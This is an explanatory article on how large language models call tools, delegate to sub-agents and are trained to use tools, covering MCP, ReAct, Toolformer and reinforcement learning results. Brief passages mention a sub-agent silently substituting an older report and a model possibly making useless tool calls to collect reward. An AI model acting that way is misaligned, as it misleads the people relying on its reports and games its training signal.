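# Tool Use and Delegation in Large Language Models

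## Tools, sub-agents and teams of agents

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more text. By itself it cannot look up a share price, run another program or change a file, so developers connect it to other software, and lately to other models, in three main ways. In a tool call, the model requests a result from an outside program such as a search engine. In delegation, it gives a subtask to a second model, which works independently and returns its result. In a group of peer agents, the agents share one task and none of them directs the others. Commercial products have used tool calls for some years and began to delegate routinely in 2025 and 2026, while peer groups are still mostly experimental.

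### Models, tools and agents

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". A chat works the same way. The software lays out the conversation as a script, with the user's line followed by a blank for the assistant's, and the model fills in the blank. Many current models also write out reasoning before the answer, which gives them more steps to work on a hard problem.

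A model handles text as tokens, numbered pieces that are often a word or part of one. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take into account at once. According to Willison's *Subagents*, the largest windows held around 1,000,000 tokens in early 2026, though tests frequently showed better results below 200,000. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the surrounding software has to resend the entire conversation each time. A long task therefore gets more expensive with every step and eventually fills the window.

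A tool is a program outside the model, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In Willison's example, the model is asked about the weather in San Francisco. It writes a call that names a weather function and the city, and the harness returns "61°, Partly cloudy". Products for programmers usually offer the model a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of these run any code the model writes.

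When this repeats often enough, with the model picking each step based on the last result, the system is an agent. People have long disagreed about what the word means. In 1994 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge was already repeating a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed the field. Before choosing a definition, Willison collected 211 from people on Twitter and sorted them, with a model's help, into 13 groups. Executives often use the word to mean a replacement for an employee, but people who build systems with large language models (LLMs) have largely settled on a narrower meaning. *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives it as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal determines when the loop should stop. Willison deliberately left open who sets the goal, since in some products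 another model does.

The narrow sense of "agent" is useful because one can check whether the programmer or the model chooses the next step. If a programmer has fixed the order in advance (search, then summarise, then translate), the system is an ordinary program that uses a model, however capable the model is. If the model can look at the search results and decide to search again, it is an agent.

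### One question, three arrangements

Suppose a user asks which of three companies grew its revenue fastest last year, and why. In this invented example, Alder grew by 15%, from $200 million to $230 million; Birch by 24%, from $50 million to $62 million; and Cedar by about 11%, from $900 million to $1 billion. Birch grew fastest, but $8 million of its revenue came from a smaller rival it bought during the year. Without that revenue, Birch grew by 8% and Alder comes first. A good answer has to mention both results.

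**One agent with tools.** A single agent searches for Alder's annual report, reads it and notes two numbers. It does the same for Birch and Cedar, then passes all six numbers to a calculator. Next it looks for the "why", finds the purchase in Birch's report, and goes back to check whether Alder or Cedar bought anything. The agent makes all of these decisions in one context window, where each step can draw on everything before it. The search engine and the calculator only return results. The drawback is that three long reports stay in the window, and the harness sends them to the model again at every step, even though the agent needed only a few lines from each.

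**A main agent with sub-agents.** The main agent holds the whole task and writes three sets of instructions, or briefs, one per company. Each brief goes to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context window, does its own searching and calculating, and returns a short report. The three can work at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product that works this way, built on the company's Claude models of 2025. One test question resembled the one about Alder, Birch and Cedar but was much larger. The task was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent searched for one thing after another and failed to find the answer, but a main agent that split the question among sub-agents got it right. Systems of several agents use more tokens, however. In Anthropic's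 data, they used about fifteen times as many as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many.

Splitting the work also separates related information. The sub-agent on Birch reads about the purchase, but without Alder's figures it cannot identify the purchase as decisive for the comparison. If the brief asked only for the growth rate and the main reasons, the report may well read "24%, on strong demand". The main agent cannot see what the sub-agent read and left out. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, it receives only the sub-agent's final message. It can send a second brief if something in the first report suggests a problem.

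**Peer agents.** Three agents receive the same question and a shared board on which all can write. One of them researches Birch and posts "24%, but $8 million of that came with a company it bought". The advantage of this setup is that the other two can read the post and check whether Alder and Cedar also bought companies, without waiting for an instruction. But all three might start with Alder, and if two of them pick different winners, no agent has the authority to settle the matter. The group needs some rule for finishing, such as a vote or a fixed number of rounds.

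Whether agents can message each other is separate from whether one of them is in charge, and products combine the two. In Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, sub-agents report to the main conversation and cannot message each other. For work that requires agents to do so, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends agent teams, a different feature that it warns is heavier and more expensive.

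### What counts as one agent

Researchers usually distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting the places where reasoning and decisions happen. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls a system single-agent if it has a "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. Such a system can use any number of tools, write out its reasoning and check its own answer for mistakes, since all of this happens in the same loop. A multi-agent system has two or more such loops, which pass messages or share a memory.

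In their notation an agent system is S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, E the environment in which they act, C the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and Ω the rules for combining the agents' work and for stopping. With one member in A, the system is single-agent. Each agent runs the same cycle:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The history hₜ holds everything the agent has seen up to step t, beginning with the task. The model applies the decision function π to this history to select an action aₜ, which is a tool call. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness appends both to the history. For the single agent in the example, h₀ is the user's question, the first action might be a search for Alder's annual report, and the first observation is a list of links. With three sub-agents, there are three histories besides the main agent's, and agents can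 learn from one another only through messages. Kim and colleagues call the overhead of compressing a history into messages a "coordination tax".

They distinguish four ways to connect several agents. In an independent system, the agents work alone and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised system, the other agents exchange messages only with a main agent, as with the three briefs. In a decentralised system, every agent can send messages to every other, as with the shared board. A hybrid system has a main agent but also allows some messages among the other agents.

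The designs differ in how often they call the model. If each agent may take up to k steps, a single agent makes at most k calls, and n independent agents make about n × k. A main agent that sends out n sub-agents for r rounds leads to about r × n × k calls, plus its own. With ten steps, three sub-agents and two rounds, this design makes over 60 calls, while a single agent makes 10. A team may therefore beat a single agent only because it does more work, so a fair comparison has to keep the total work equal. Kim and colleagues did this by allowing each member of a team fewer steps.

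Counting loops usually gives a clear answer. Two copies of the same model with separate histories are two agents. A single model that writes a program to run dozens of tools and filter their output, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can, remains one agent because the program only follows the model's instructions. A translation tool with a language model inside is still a tool if it turns one passage into another and never chooses what to do next.

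Sub-agents are hard to classify. If we count loops, a main agent with one sub-agent is a multi-agent system. For the main agent, though, using a sub-agent is like making any other tool call: the model writes a request, waits, and reads the result. Willison describes sub-agents this way, and in Anthropic's kit the main agent starts one by calling the Agent tool. Both descriptions are correct, because "tool call" describes the form of the request and "multi-agent system" describes what happens after it.

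### From writing text to handing out work

Early large language models only wrote text; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, answered from what it had learned in training. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and quote what it found. In early 2023 researchers at Meta published Toolformer, a model that learned to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own writing, and the same year OpenAI opened tool calls to outside developers. By August 2025 several products ran more than one copy of a model on a request. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that hand-written prompts still determined much of how the copies divided the work; the research group expected developers to train models to start and coordinate other copies themselves. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released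 products for managing teams of agents, as Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing* (2026) reported. Sub-agents became generally available in Codex, OpenAI's product for programmers, on 16 March, and Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, called the feature very similar to the one in Claude Code. At first Codex users had to request sub-agents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, documentation from the time of the GPT-5.5 model. Claude Code often starts them without being asked. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a setting named "ultra" that runs four agents in parallel by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may delegate without being asked under this setting, while at most other levels the user still has to request it.

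A model can now decide, in the middle of a task, to delegate work to another model. How well this goes seems to depend on how much the second model behaves like a tool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls, with a well-defined request and response, and struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. A calculator asked for the growth from 50 to 62 returns 24% every time. A sub-agent given the same task might add, without being asked, that a purchase accounts for most of the growth. It might also fail to find last year's report, use the one from the year before, and not mention the substitution. Both are possible because a sub-agent, unlike a calculator, can reason and decide how to do the work.

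## How a tool call works and how models learn to make one

### One call from start to finish

Before a model can request Birch's revenue, its context window must include a description of a tool that can look it up. The harness puts descriptions of the available tools there, ahead of the user's question. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. A hypothetical tool named get_revenue might have the sentence "Annual revenue of a company in millions of dollars" and a schema with two required inputs, the company as text and the year as a whole number. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives a tool's schema and results but never its code.

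To make a call, the model writes text one token at a time, as it does for an answer, so the software needs a way to tell the two apart. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fast and Slow*, describe a typical one. The model puts its request between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the software stops the model, runs the tool and inserts the outcome between another pair of markers, and the model continues writing from there. Developers who use a commercial model rarely see the markers. They receive the request as structured data with three main fields, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists as an identifier, the tool's name and the input. Slightly simplified, a request for Birch's revenue looks like this:

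```
{"id": "call_1", "name": "get_revenue",
 "input": {"company": "Birch", "year": 2025}}
```

The harness answers with the result under the same identifier:

```
{"id": "call_1", "content": "62", "is_error": false}
```

Before running the call, the harness checks that the tool exists and that the input fits the schema. If the model had written "last year" instead of 2025, the input would have failed the check, and the harness would have returned an error message so the model could correct the input. The harness may also wait for the user's approval before an action with consequences, such as deleting a file.

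The harness then sends the model a new request with the original messages, the model's call and the result. In Anthropic's interface, each response includes a stop reason. As long as the reason is "tool_use", the harness runs the tools and sends the conversation back. Any other reason ends the loop, usually because the model has finished its answer, but sometimes because it has reached a token limit or refused. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the model uses the history hₜ to choose an action aₜ on each pass, the action produces an observation oₜ, and both are added to the history.

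For the question about Birch, the history h₀ holds the tool descriptions and the user's question. The action a₀ is the request above, and the observation o₀ is the result, 62. The harness appends both to make h₁. Given h₁, the model writes a₁, a request for the 2024 figure, and the result o₁ is 50. Given h₂, which adds a₁ and o₁, the model can call a calculator or write directly that revenue grew by 24%. If the harness left o₀ out of h₁, the model would have to look up the 62 again.

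Some tools, unlike the model, keep information between calls. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to use a Python interpreter that keeps its variables from one call to the next. They write the state at step τ as (x, H_τ, E_τ), where x is the problem, H_τ the history and E_τ the condition of the interpreter. Code the model writes at step five can use a table stored at step two, even if the table never appeared in the context window.

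Most tools run on the developer's side. For a few common ones, including web search, Anthropic runs both the tool and the loop on its own servers, so a single request may trigger several searches before any response arrives. If the model reaches the loop's limit on rounds, the developer gets an unfinished response marked as paused and can send it back to continue.

### Many calls and many tools

The six revenue figures in the example do not depend on one another, so a model can request all of them in one turn. The harness runs the six calls in parallel and matches results to requests by their identifiers. The model then runs twice, once to write the requests and once to read the results, whereas six calls in sequence take seven runs. The model can search for the reason behind Birch's growth only after it has the results, because they show that Birch grew fastest.

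Parallel calls save time, but every result still ends up in the context window. A model can avoid this by writing a program that calls the tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which describes features from November 2025, gives the example of finding out who in a team of 20 overspent on travel in one quarter. With ordinary calls, the model fetches each person's expenses, receives some 2,000 lines of flights, hotels and meals, and has to add them up itself. With the newer feature, it writes one short Python program that fetches the expenses and the budgets, adds up the totals and prints the names of those over the limit. The program pauses whenever it needs a result from the harness, and only the two or three names it prints reach the model.

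In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, this cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose much less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, so the main benefit seems to be lower cost. OpenAI offers a similar feature in which the model writes JavaScript. The method can keep important details from reaching the model. For example, a program that pulls only the revenue figures from three annual reports would discard the sentence about Birch's purchase. Anthropic recommends ordinary calls for tasks where the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

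The descriptions also take up space. In an example from Anthropic, an agent connected to five common workplace services has 58 tools, and their descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. In one of the company's own systems, the descriptions took up 134,000 tokens. Long lists also lead to mistakes, especially when tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and another that notifies a channel.

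The solution is to let the model search for tools. The context window initially contains a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools that the model needs constantly. When a task involves the code-hosting service GitHub, the model searches for "github", and the harness adds the full descriptions of the matching tools to the context window. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the text in the window before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the later model suggests that newer models handle long lists better, but searching still saves tokens. OpenAI has supported the same technique since GPT-5.4. In its version, a program that calls tools cannot search for new ones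 while it is running, so the model has to load them first.

Even when the model has found the right tool, the schema doesn't fully specify how to call it. A schema can require a due date to be text, for example, but "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both text, and the service behind the tool may accept only one of them. Anthropic lets developers add a few sample calls to a tool's description, which raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on its internal test of complicated inputs.

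### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a shared format for connecting applications to outside services. Before then, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service, so connecting five applications to 20 services could require 100 connectors. With MCP, each service needs one server, a program that offers its tools, and each application needs one client, the part of the harness that communicates with servers. The same connections require 20 servers and five clients.

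Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the messages between client and server, including one for listing the server's tools and another for calling a tool. It also defines the format of descriptions, results and errors. The harness, rather than the model, uses the protocol. It fetches the descriptions, shows them to the model, and translates the model's request into a call to the server. The developer decides how the harness does this and how it presents the tools to users. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

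A server reports an error in one of two ways, depending on whether the model can probably fix it. If the server has no tool with the requested name, it returns a protocol error, which the client may pass on to the model. If a flight-booking tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. The client should pass this result on to the model so that it can try another date.

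The version of 28 July 2026 changed how servers keep track of a conversation. Previously, a client opened a session with a server and had to attach the session's number to every later message. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate, each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a shop's server has to remember a basket, it returns an identifier for the basket, and the model includes that identifier in its next call. The maintainers came to prefer this because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. However, the model also has to copy the identifier correctly.

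In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on money and new projects, while the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement left technical decisions to the existing maintainers. Under the project's Model Context Protocol governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. Both work at Anthropic. Soria Parra co-invented the protocol, and the project announced Delimarsky's promotion in an April update, Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's employees therefore still have the final say on technical matters, though two thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project must also approve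 changes to the governance rules.

Use has grown quickly. The project counted 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025 and, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the final version, close to 500 million by July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 servers, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

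### Teaching by example: ReAct and Toolformer

Training a model only to continue text does not specifically teach it to write a request and wait for the result. The first widely used remedy was to change the prompt rather than the model. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues put a few worked examples in the context window of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each example repeated a cycle of a written thought, an action and an observation. For a question about two magazines, the thought might be that the model needs the first one's founding date, the action might be a Wikipedia search, and the observation might be the opening lines of the article. The model then followed the same pattern on new questions. Agents still work this way, and the pattern is now known as tool-integrated reasoning.

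ReAct's results in 2022 were mixed. On a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, it scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for written reasoning without a search tool. On questions that required combining several articles, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on these questions and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. In 23% of ReAct's failures, the search had returned nothing useful, and the model often could not recover.

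Examples in a prompt take up part of the context window, and they work only as well as the model imitates them. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta instead trained the model to recognize where a call helps, without people marking the places by hand. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible calls throughout a large collection of web text, ran them all, and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

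The measure of prediction is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Toolformer adds up the loss over the tokens after position i, where the call would go:

Lᵢ(z) = − Σⱼ₌ᵢ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here xⱼ are the tokens of the original text, z is whatever the researchers put in front of it, and the weights w sum to one and fall to zero after five tokens. The rule keeps a call if

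min(Lᵢ(nothing), Lᵢ(call without result)) − Lᵢ(call with result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold set in advance. The first term takes the better of two alternatives, no call at all and a call whose result is missing. A call therefore survives only if its result helps, and not if the mere wording of the request already gives the answer away.

In the invented sentence "Revenue rose from $50 million to $62 million, an increase of 24%," a candidate calculator call comes just before "24". Suppose the model gives "24" a probability of 0.02 (a loss of 3.91) without the calculator's result and 0.9 (a loss of 0.11) with it. The first token has a weight of one third, so if nothing else changes, the weighted loss falls by (3.91 − 0.11) / 3, or about 1.27. This exceeds the threshold τ = 1, so the call stays in the text. A calendar call at the same place would leave the probability of "24" unchanged, so the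 rule would delete that call.

Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls. On ASDiv, a set of school mathematics problems, it answered 40.4% correctly, while GPT-3, about 25 times as large, reached 14.0%. But they had sampled each call separately, so the model never saw an example in which one tool's result became the input of the next. It also could not refine a search after a poor result. The filter favours calls that help predict existing text, which is quite different from solving a new problem.

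Developers later trained models on complete records of successful work, in which each call follows from earlier results. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for common tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact schemas. The company says Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it does with a custom tool for the same job.

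### Reinforcement learning on final answers

A model that learns by copying is trained only on situations its teacher encountered. Reinforcement learning lets the model try the tools itself and adjusts it according to how the attempts turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced a common version for mathematics, which compares several attempts at the same question. One round of training with tools goes as follows.

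The model first makes K separate runs at a question, calling tools as it likes. Since it picks its tokens partly at random, the runs differ. A checking program then compares each final answer with the known solution and gives the run a score r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Next, each score becomes an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse the run did than the group:

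A⁽ᵏ⁾ = (r⁽ᵏ⁾ − mean of the K scores) / (standard deviation of the K scores + ε)

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. Training then makes the tokens in runs with a positive advantage more probable and those in runs with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model is asked in four separate runs how fast Birch grew without the company it bought. In the first run, it looks up the revenue and the purchase and correctly calculates (62 − 8 − 50) / 50 = 8%. In the second, it never looks for a purchase and answers 24%. In the third, it finds the purchase but adds the $8 million instead of subtracting it, and answers 40%. In the fourth, it runs the same search twice and answers 8%. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every score is 0.5 away from the mean. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1.

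Every token that the model wrote in a run receives the advantage of the whole run. The fourth run's pointless second search becomes more probable along with the rest, and the second run's good revenue lookup becomes less probable. Over thousands of questions, these errors partly cancel out, because useful lookups appear more often in runs that succeed. If all four runs are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A rare success has a large effect, because if only one run is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

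The text of a run also contains tokens that the model did not write, namely the results of its calls. Training usually leaves these out of the loss. For one run, the direction of the update is

A · Σₜ mₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ are the tokens of the run, and mₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for one that came from a tool. The model still reads the "62" from get_revenue, and its later tokens depend on it. But no part of the update makes the model more likely to produce "62" itself. Without the mask, training would also push the model to predict web pages and program output, over which it has no control, and might even encourage it to write results instead of requesting them. Jin and colleagues, who trained models to use a search engine in *Search-R1* (2025), compared both versions and got better answers with the mask.

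The scoring rule can cover the format of a tool call as well as the answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models this way. They gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added a format score of +1 for a well-formed tool call, 0 for one with small faults and −1 for an invalid one. The format score gives the model something to learn from early in training, when it can hardly produce a valid call, let alone a correct answer.

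Chen and colleagues trained models only on mathematics with a code interpreter, then tested them on other material, including graduate-level science questions. On three such general tests, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% without the tool, 38.7% with the tool before the training, and 53.2% with the tool after it. Models of the same size trained with three other methods of reinforcement learning with tools scored between 48.9% and 52.1%, so most of the improvement does not depend on the details of Chen and colleagues' method. The main comparison does not include a model that received the same training without a tool, so some of the gain may come from practice at mathematics.

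### A full recipe from 2026

Cheng and colleagues started from stronger models, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, which write long reasoning before they answer. These models solved hard problems well in text alone and rarely used the Python interpreter. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the larger model made almost no calls, yet having the tool available lowered its accuracy from 66% to 58%.

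When the larger model did use the tool, it tended to do so too late. In one problem that asks for a number of patterns, it worked out 2420/32 = 75.625 in text, which cannot be right because a count has to be a whole number. It then wrote a program that made the same wrong assumptions and dropped the remainder when dividing, and it answered 75. After training, the model computed the intermediate quantities one by one in the interpreter and got the correct answer, 88.

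Training has two stages. The model first learns to copy a teacher model, then goes through reinforcement learning. The researchers compared two open models as teachers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which had almost identical accuracy but used the tool differently. GPT-OSS-120B used it on 99.7% of problems, in short pieces of code that built on earlier ones. MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4% and wrote longer programs that started from scratch. The smaller Qwen3 model learned better from GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers were more accurate and about half as long as when it was trained on MiniMax-M2.7's work, and it made about 29 calls per problem instead of barely more than one. Cheng and colleagues think that a small model can write short pieces of code more reliably, and can use each result before it plans the next step.

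They also kept only the problems that the teacher solved much more often with the tool than without it. Training on these gave the smaller model 75.0% accuracy with the tool on the 2025 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics competition, compared with 69.6% when it was trained on randomly chosen problems.

Training the model to copy only runs with tool calls made it much worse at reasoning without tools. On BeyondAIME, the smaller model's accuracy without the tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts hit the token limit before reaching an answer. It had learned to write programs and use their results, so when it had no interpreter, it made up the results and reasoned from them. In one case it went through several rounds of writing code, inventing a result and drawing a conclusion, then repeated a meaningless line more than 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

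To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues added examples of reasoning in text alone to the training data. This brought accuracy without the tool back to 49.0% and barely changed results with the tool. They also removed examples longer than 16,000 tokens to save computing time, which unexpectedly raised accuracy with the tool on HMMT from 78.3% to 82.5%. In the second stage, each of the 4,325 olympiad-level problems appeared once with the tool and once without.

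In that second stage, Cheng and colleagues scored each run only on its final answer. They gave no credit for calling the tool, since a model might learn to make useless calls for the credit, and instead relied on problems that are hard to solve by text alone. Chen and colleagues' extra credit for well-formed calls does not necessarily contradict this choice, because their models began without any training in tool use, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had already learned the format by copying.

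The table gives both models' accuracy in percent, averaged over eight attempts per problem. "Before" refers to the original Qwen3 models without the tool.

| Test | 4 billion: before | After, no tool | After, with tool | 30 billion: before | After, no tool | After, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
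| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The training also mostly improved reasoning without tools. The one decline, for the smaller model on AIME 2025, amounts to eight attempts out of 240 and may be due to chance. The interpreter therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. On BeyondAIME, the larger model gained 16.6 points in total, and about five of them appear even when it has no tool to call. Most of the rest presumably comes from using code for work that would be impractical in written reasoning, such as searching through thousands of cases.

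Copying alone would not have achieved this for the smaller model. In the experiments on how to choose examples, its accuracy on BeyondAIME with the tool stayed around 53% after the first stage, no better than the original model's accuracy using text alone. The final model, which copied from a larger set of examples and then went through reinforcement learning, reached 71.3%.

Training can also break down in the second stage. Cheng and colleagues started it from three versions of the larger model, trained on the copied examples for one, eight and 16 passes. Only the eight-pass version trained successfully. The one-pass version already called the tool often but not usefully, and reinforcement learning made this problem worse. The 16-pass version failed even though it had the highest single-attempt accuracy of the three, so choosing a starting point by accuracy would have been a mistake. Cheng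 and colleagues instead looked at answer length and how often at least one of several attempts succeeded.

The third version's failure is related to a mismatch between two programs. Developers use one to produce the runs and another to train on them, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This gap was about five times as large in the third version as in the second. Tool results add to the problem even when a mask keeps them out of the loss. They put text into the history that the model would not have written itself, and after such text the model more often picks tokens to which it assigns very low probability, which makes the updates unstable.

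Two measures kept the training of the larger model stable. At first, the researchers divided each batch of runs into four parts and updated the model after each part, so the runs in the last part came from a version three updates old. Training collapsed, and it became stable only once they made a single update per batch and then collected new runs. The second measure was needed because the larger model sends each token through only a few of its many internal sub-networks, and the two programs did not always choose the same ones. The researchers recorded the choice during the run and reused it in training, which improved the results further.

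All of this depends on answers that a program can check. From the second-stage problems, Cheng and colleagues removed proof questions and questions whose answers had no fixed form. They would also have removed the original question about Alder, Birch and Cedar, because its answer must explain why the fastest-growing company grew.

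## What tools add to a model's reasoning

After training, Cheng and colleagues' larger model scored 11.5 points higher on BeyondAIME with the Python interpreter than without it. The interpreter holds no solutions to competition problems, and the model can already do arithmetic in text, so the source of the gain is not obvious. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool lets a model reach solutions it would almost never produce in text alone, either because it would have to guess some information or because the text would be too long.

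### Which answers a model can reach

For a question x, a model assigns each possible text y a probability p(y | x). The model's support is the set of texts with a probability above zero. This set is too large to be useful, because a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. Lin and Xu therefore set a minimum ε and call the result the empirical support:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

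It is easiest to think of y as an answer, because any one long text is improbable. With ε = 0.001, the empirical support then contains the answers that the model gives at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

Reinforcement learning on text alone does little to enlarge a model's support, the set of outputs it has a realistic chance of producing, because training makes successful runs more probable but cannot reward a solution that never appears in a run. A tool gets around this limit by adding text that the model did not have to produce itself.

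To prove the point, Lin and Xu compare a language model with a tool and the same model without one. The model with the tool can always decline to use it, so it can write anything the other can. Now suppose that the solution y* requires the output of a black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string whenever it receives that input again. With the tool, the model obtains the string in one call. Without it, the model has to guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the rest of the solution is equally probable in both cases, then

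q(y*) = p(y*) · 2⁻ᵐ

where p is the probability with the tool and q the probability without it. For p = 0.5 and a string of 20 bits, q is about 0.0000005. With ε = 0.001, the solution is in the support of the model with the tool and outside that of the other.

This argument applies only to tools whose output no reasoning can predict, and a Python interpreter usually isn't one. Given enough steps, a model could in principle work out in text anything the interpreter calculates. The practical case for using tools in mathematics therefore depends on how long that text would be.

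### A million steps in a few dozen tokens

Suppose a user asks how many of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 are divisible by the sum of their digits. The number 18 is one of them, because 1 + 8 = 9 and 9 divides 18. A model that checks every number in text needs a million steps. At ten tokens a step, this takes ten million tokens, ten times what a context window of 1,000,000 tokens can hold. The same check in Python takes a few dozen tokens:

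```
sum(n % sum(map(int, str(n))) == 0 for n in range(1, 1000001))
```

Raising the limit to ten million adds one digit to the program and at least 90 million tokens to the text. Lin and Xu find the same contrast in other procedures. A program can solve 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns in one library call, while a text solution has to deal with a million coefficients before it describes the calculation.

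A second definition is the feasible support under a token budget B. All texts that carry out the same algorithm count as one strategy. A strategy is feasible if the model can produce at least one text that carries it out within B tokens, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. However large B is, some problems are so big that working through them in text exceeds the budget, while the program still fits. Therefore, under every budget, some strategies are feasible only for the model with the tool.

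The theorem concerns strategies, though, and a problem may have more than one. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one is impractical in text, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 in a single line. The budget also limits only tokens, not running time. A loop over 10²⁰ numbers is just as short to write, but at a billion steps a second it would run for about 3,000 years. The reduction in tokens also disappears if the model has to type in the data, so the million coefficients must already be in a file that the interpreter can read.

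In practice, a model with a tool can fail at problems it could solve without one. In the work of Chen and colleagues, an untrained model did worse on general tests when given a code interpreter, and it lost even more on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where its score fell from 51.9% to 18.0%. Training raised the score to 86.0%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Python tool led a model of this size into a long and incorrect solution of a competition problem.

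### Success over many attempts

Lin and Xu tested the theory on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then compared it with the original model working in text alone. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. They tested both models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, and on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection.

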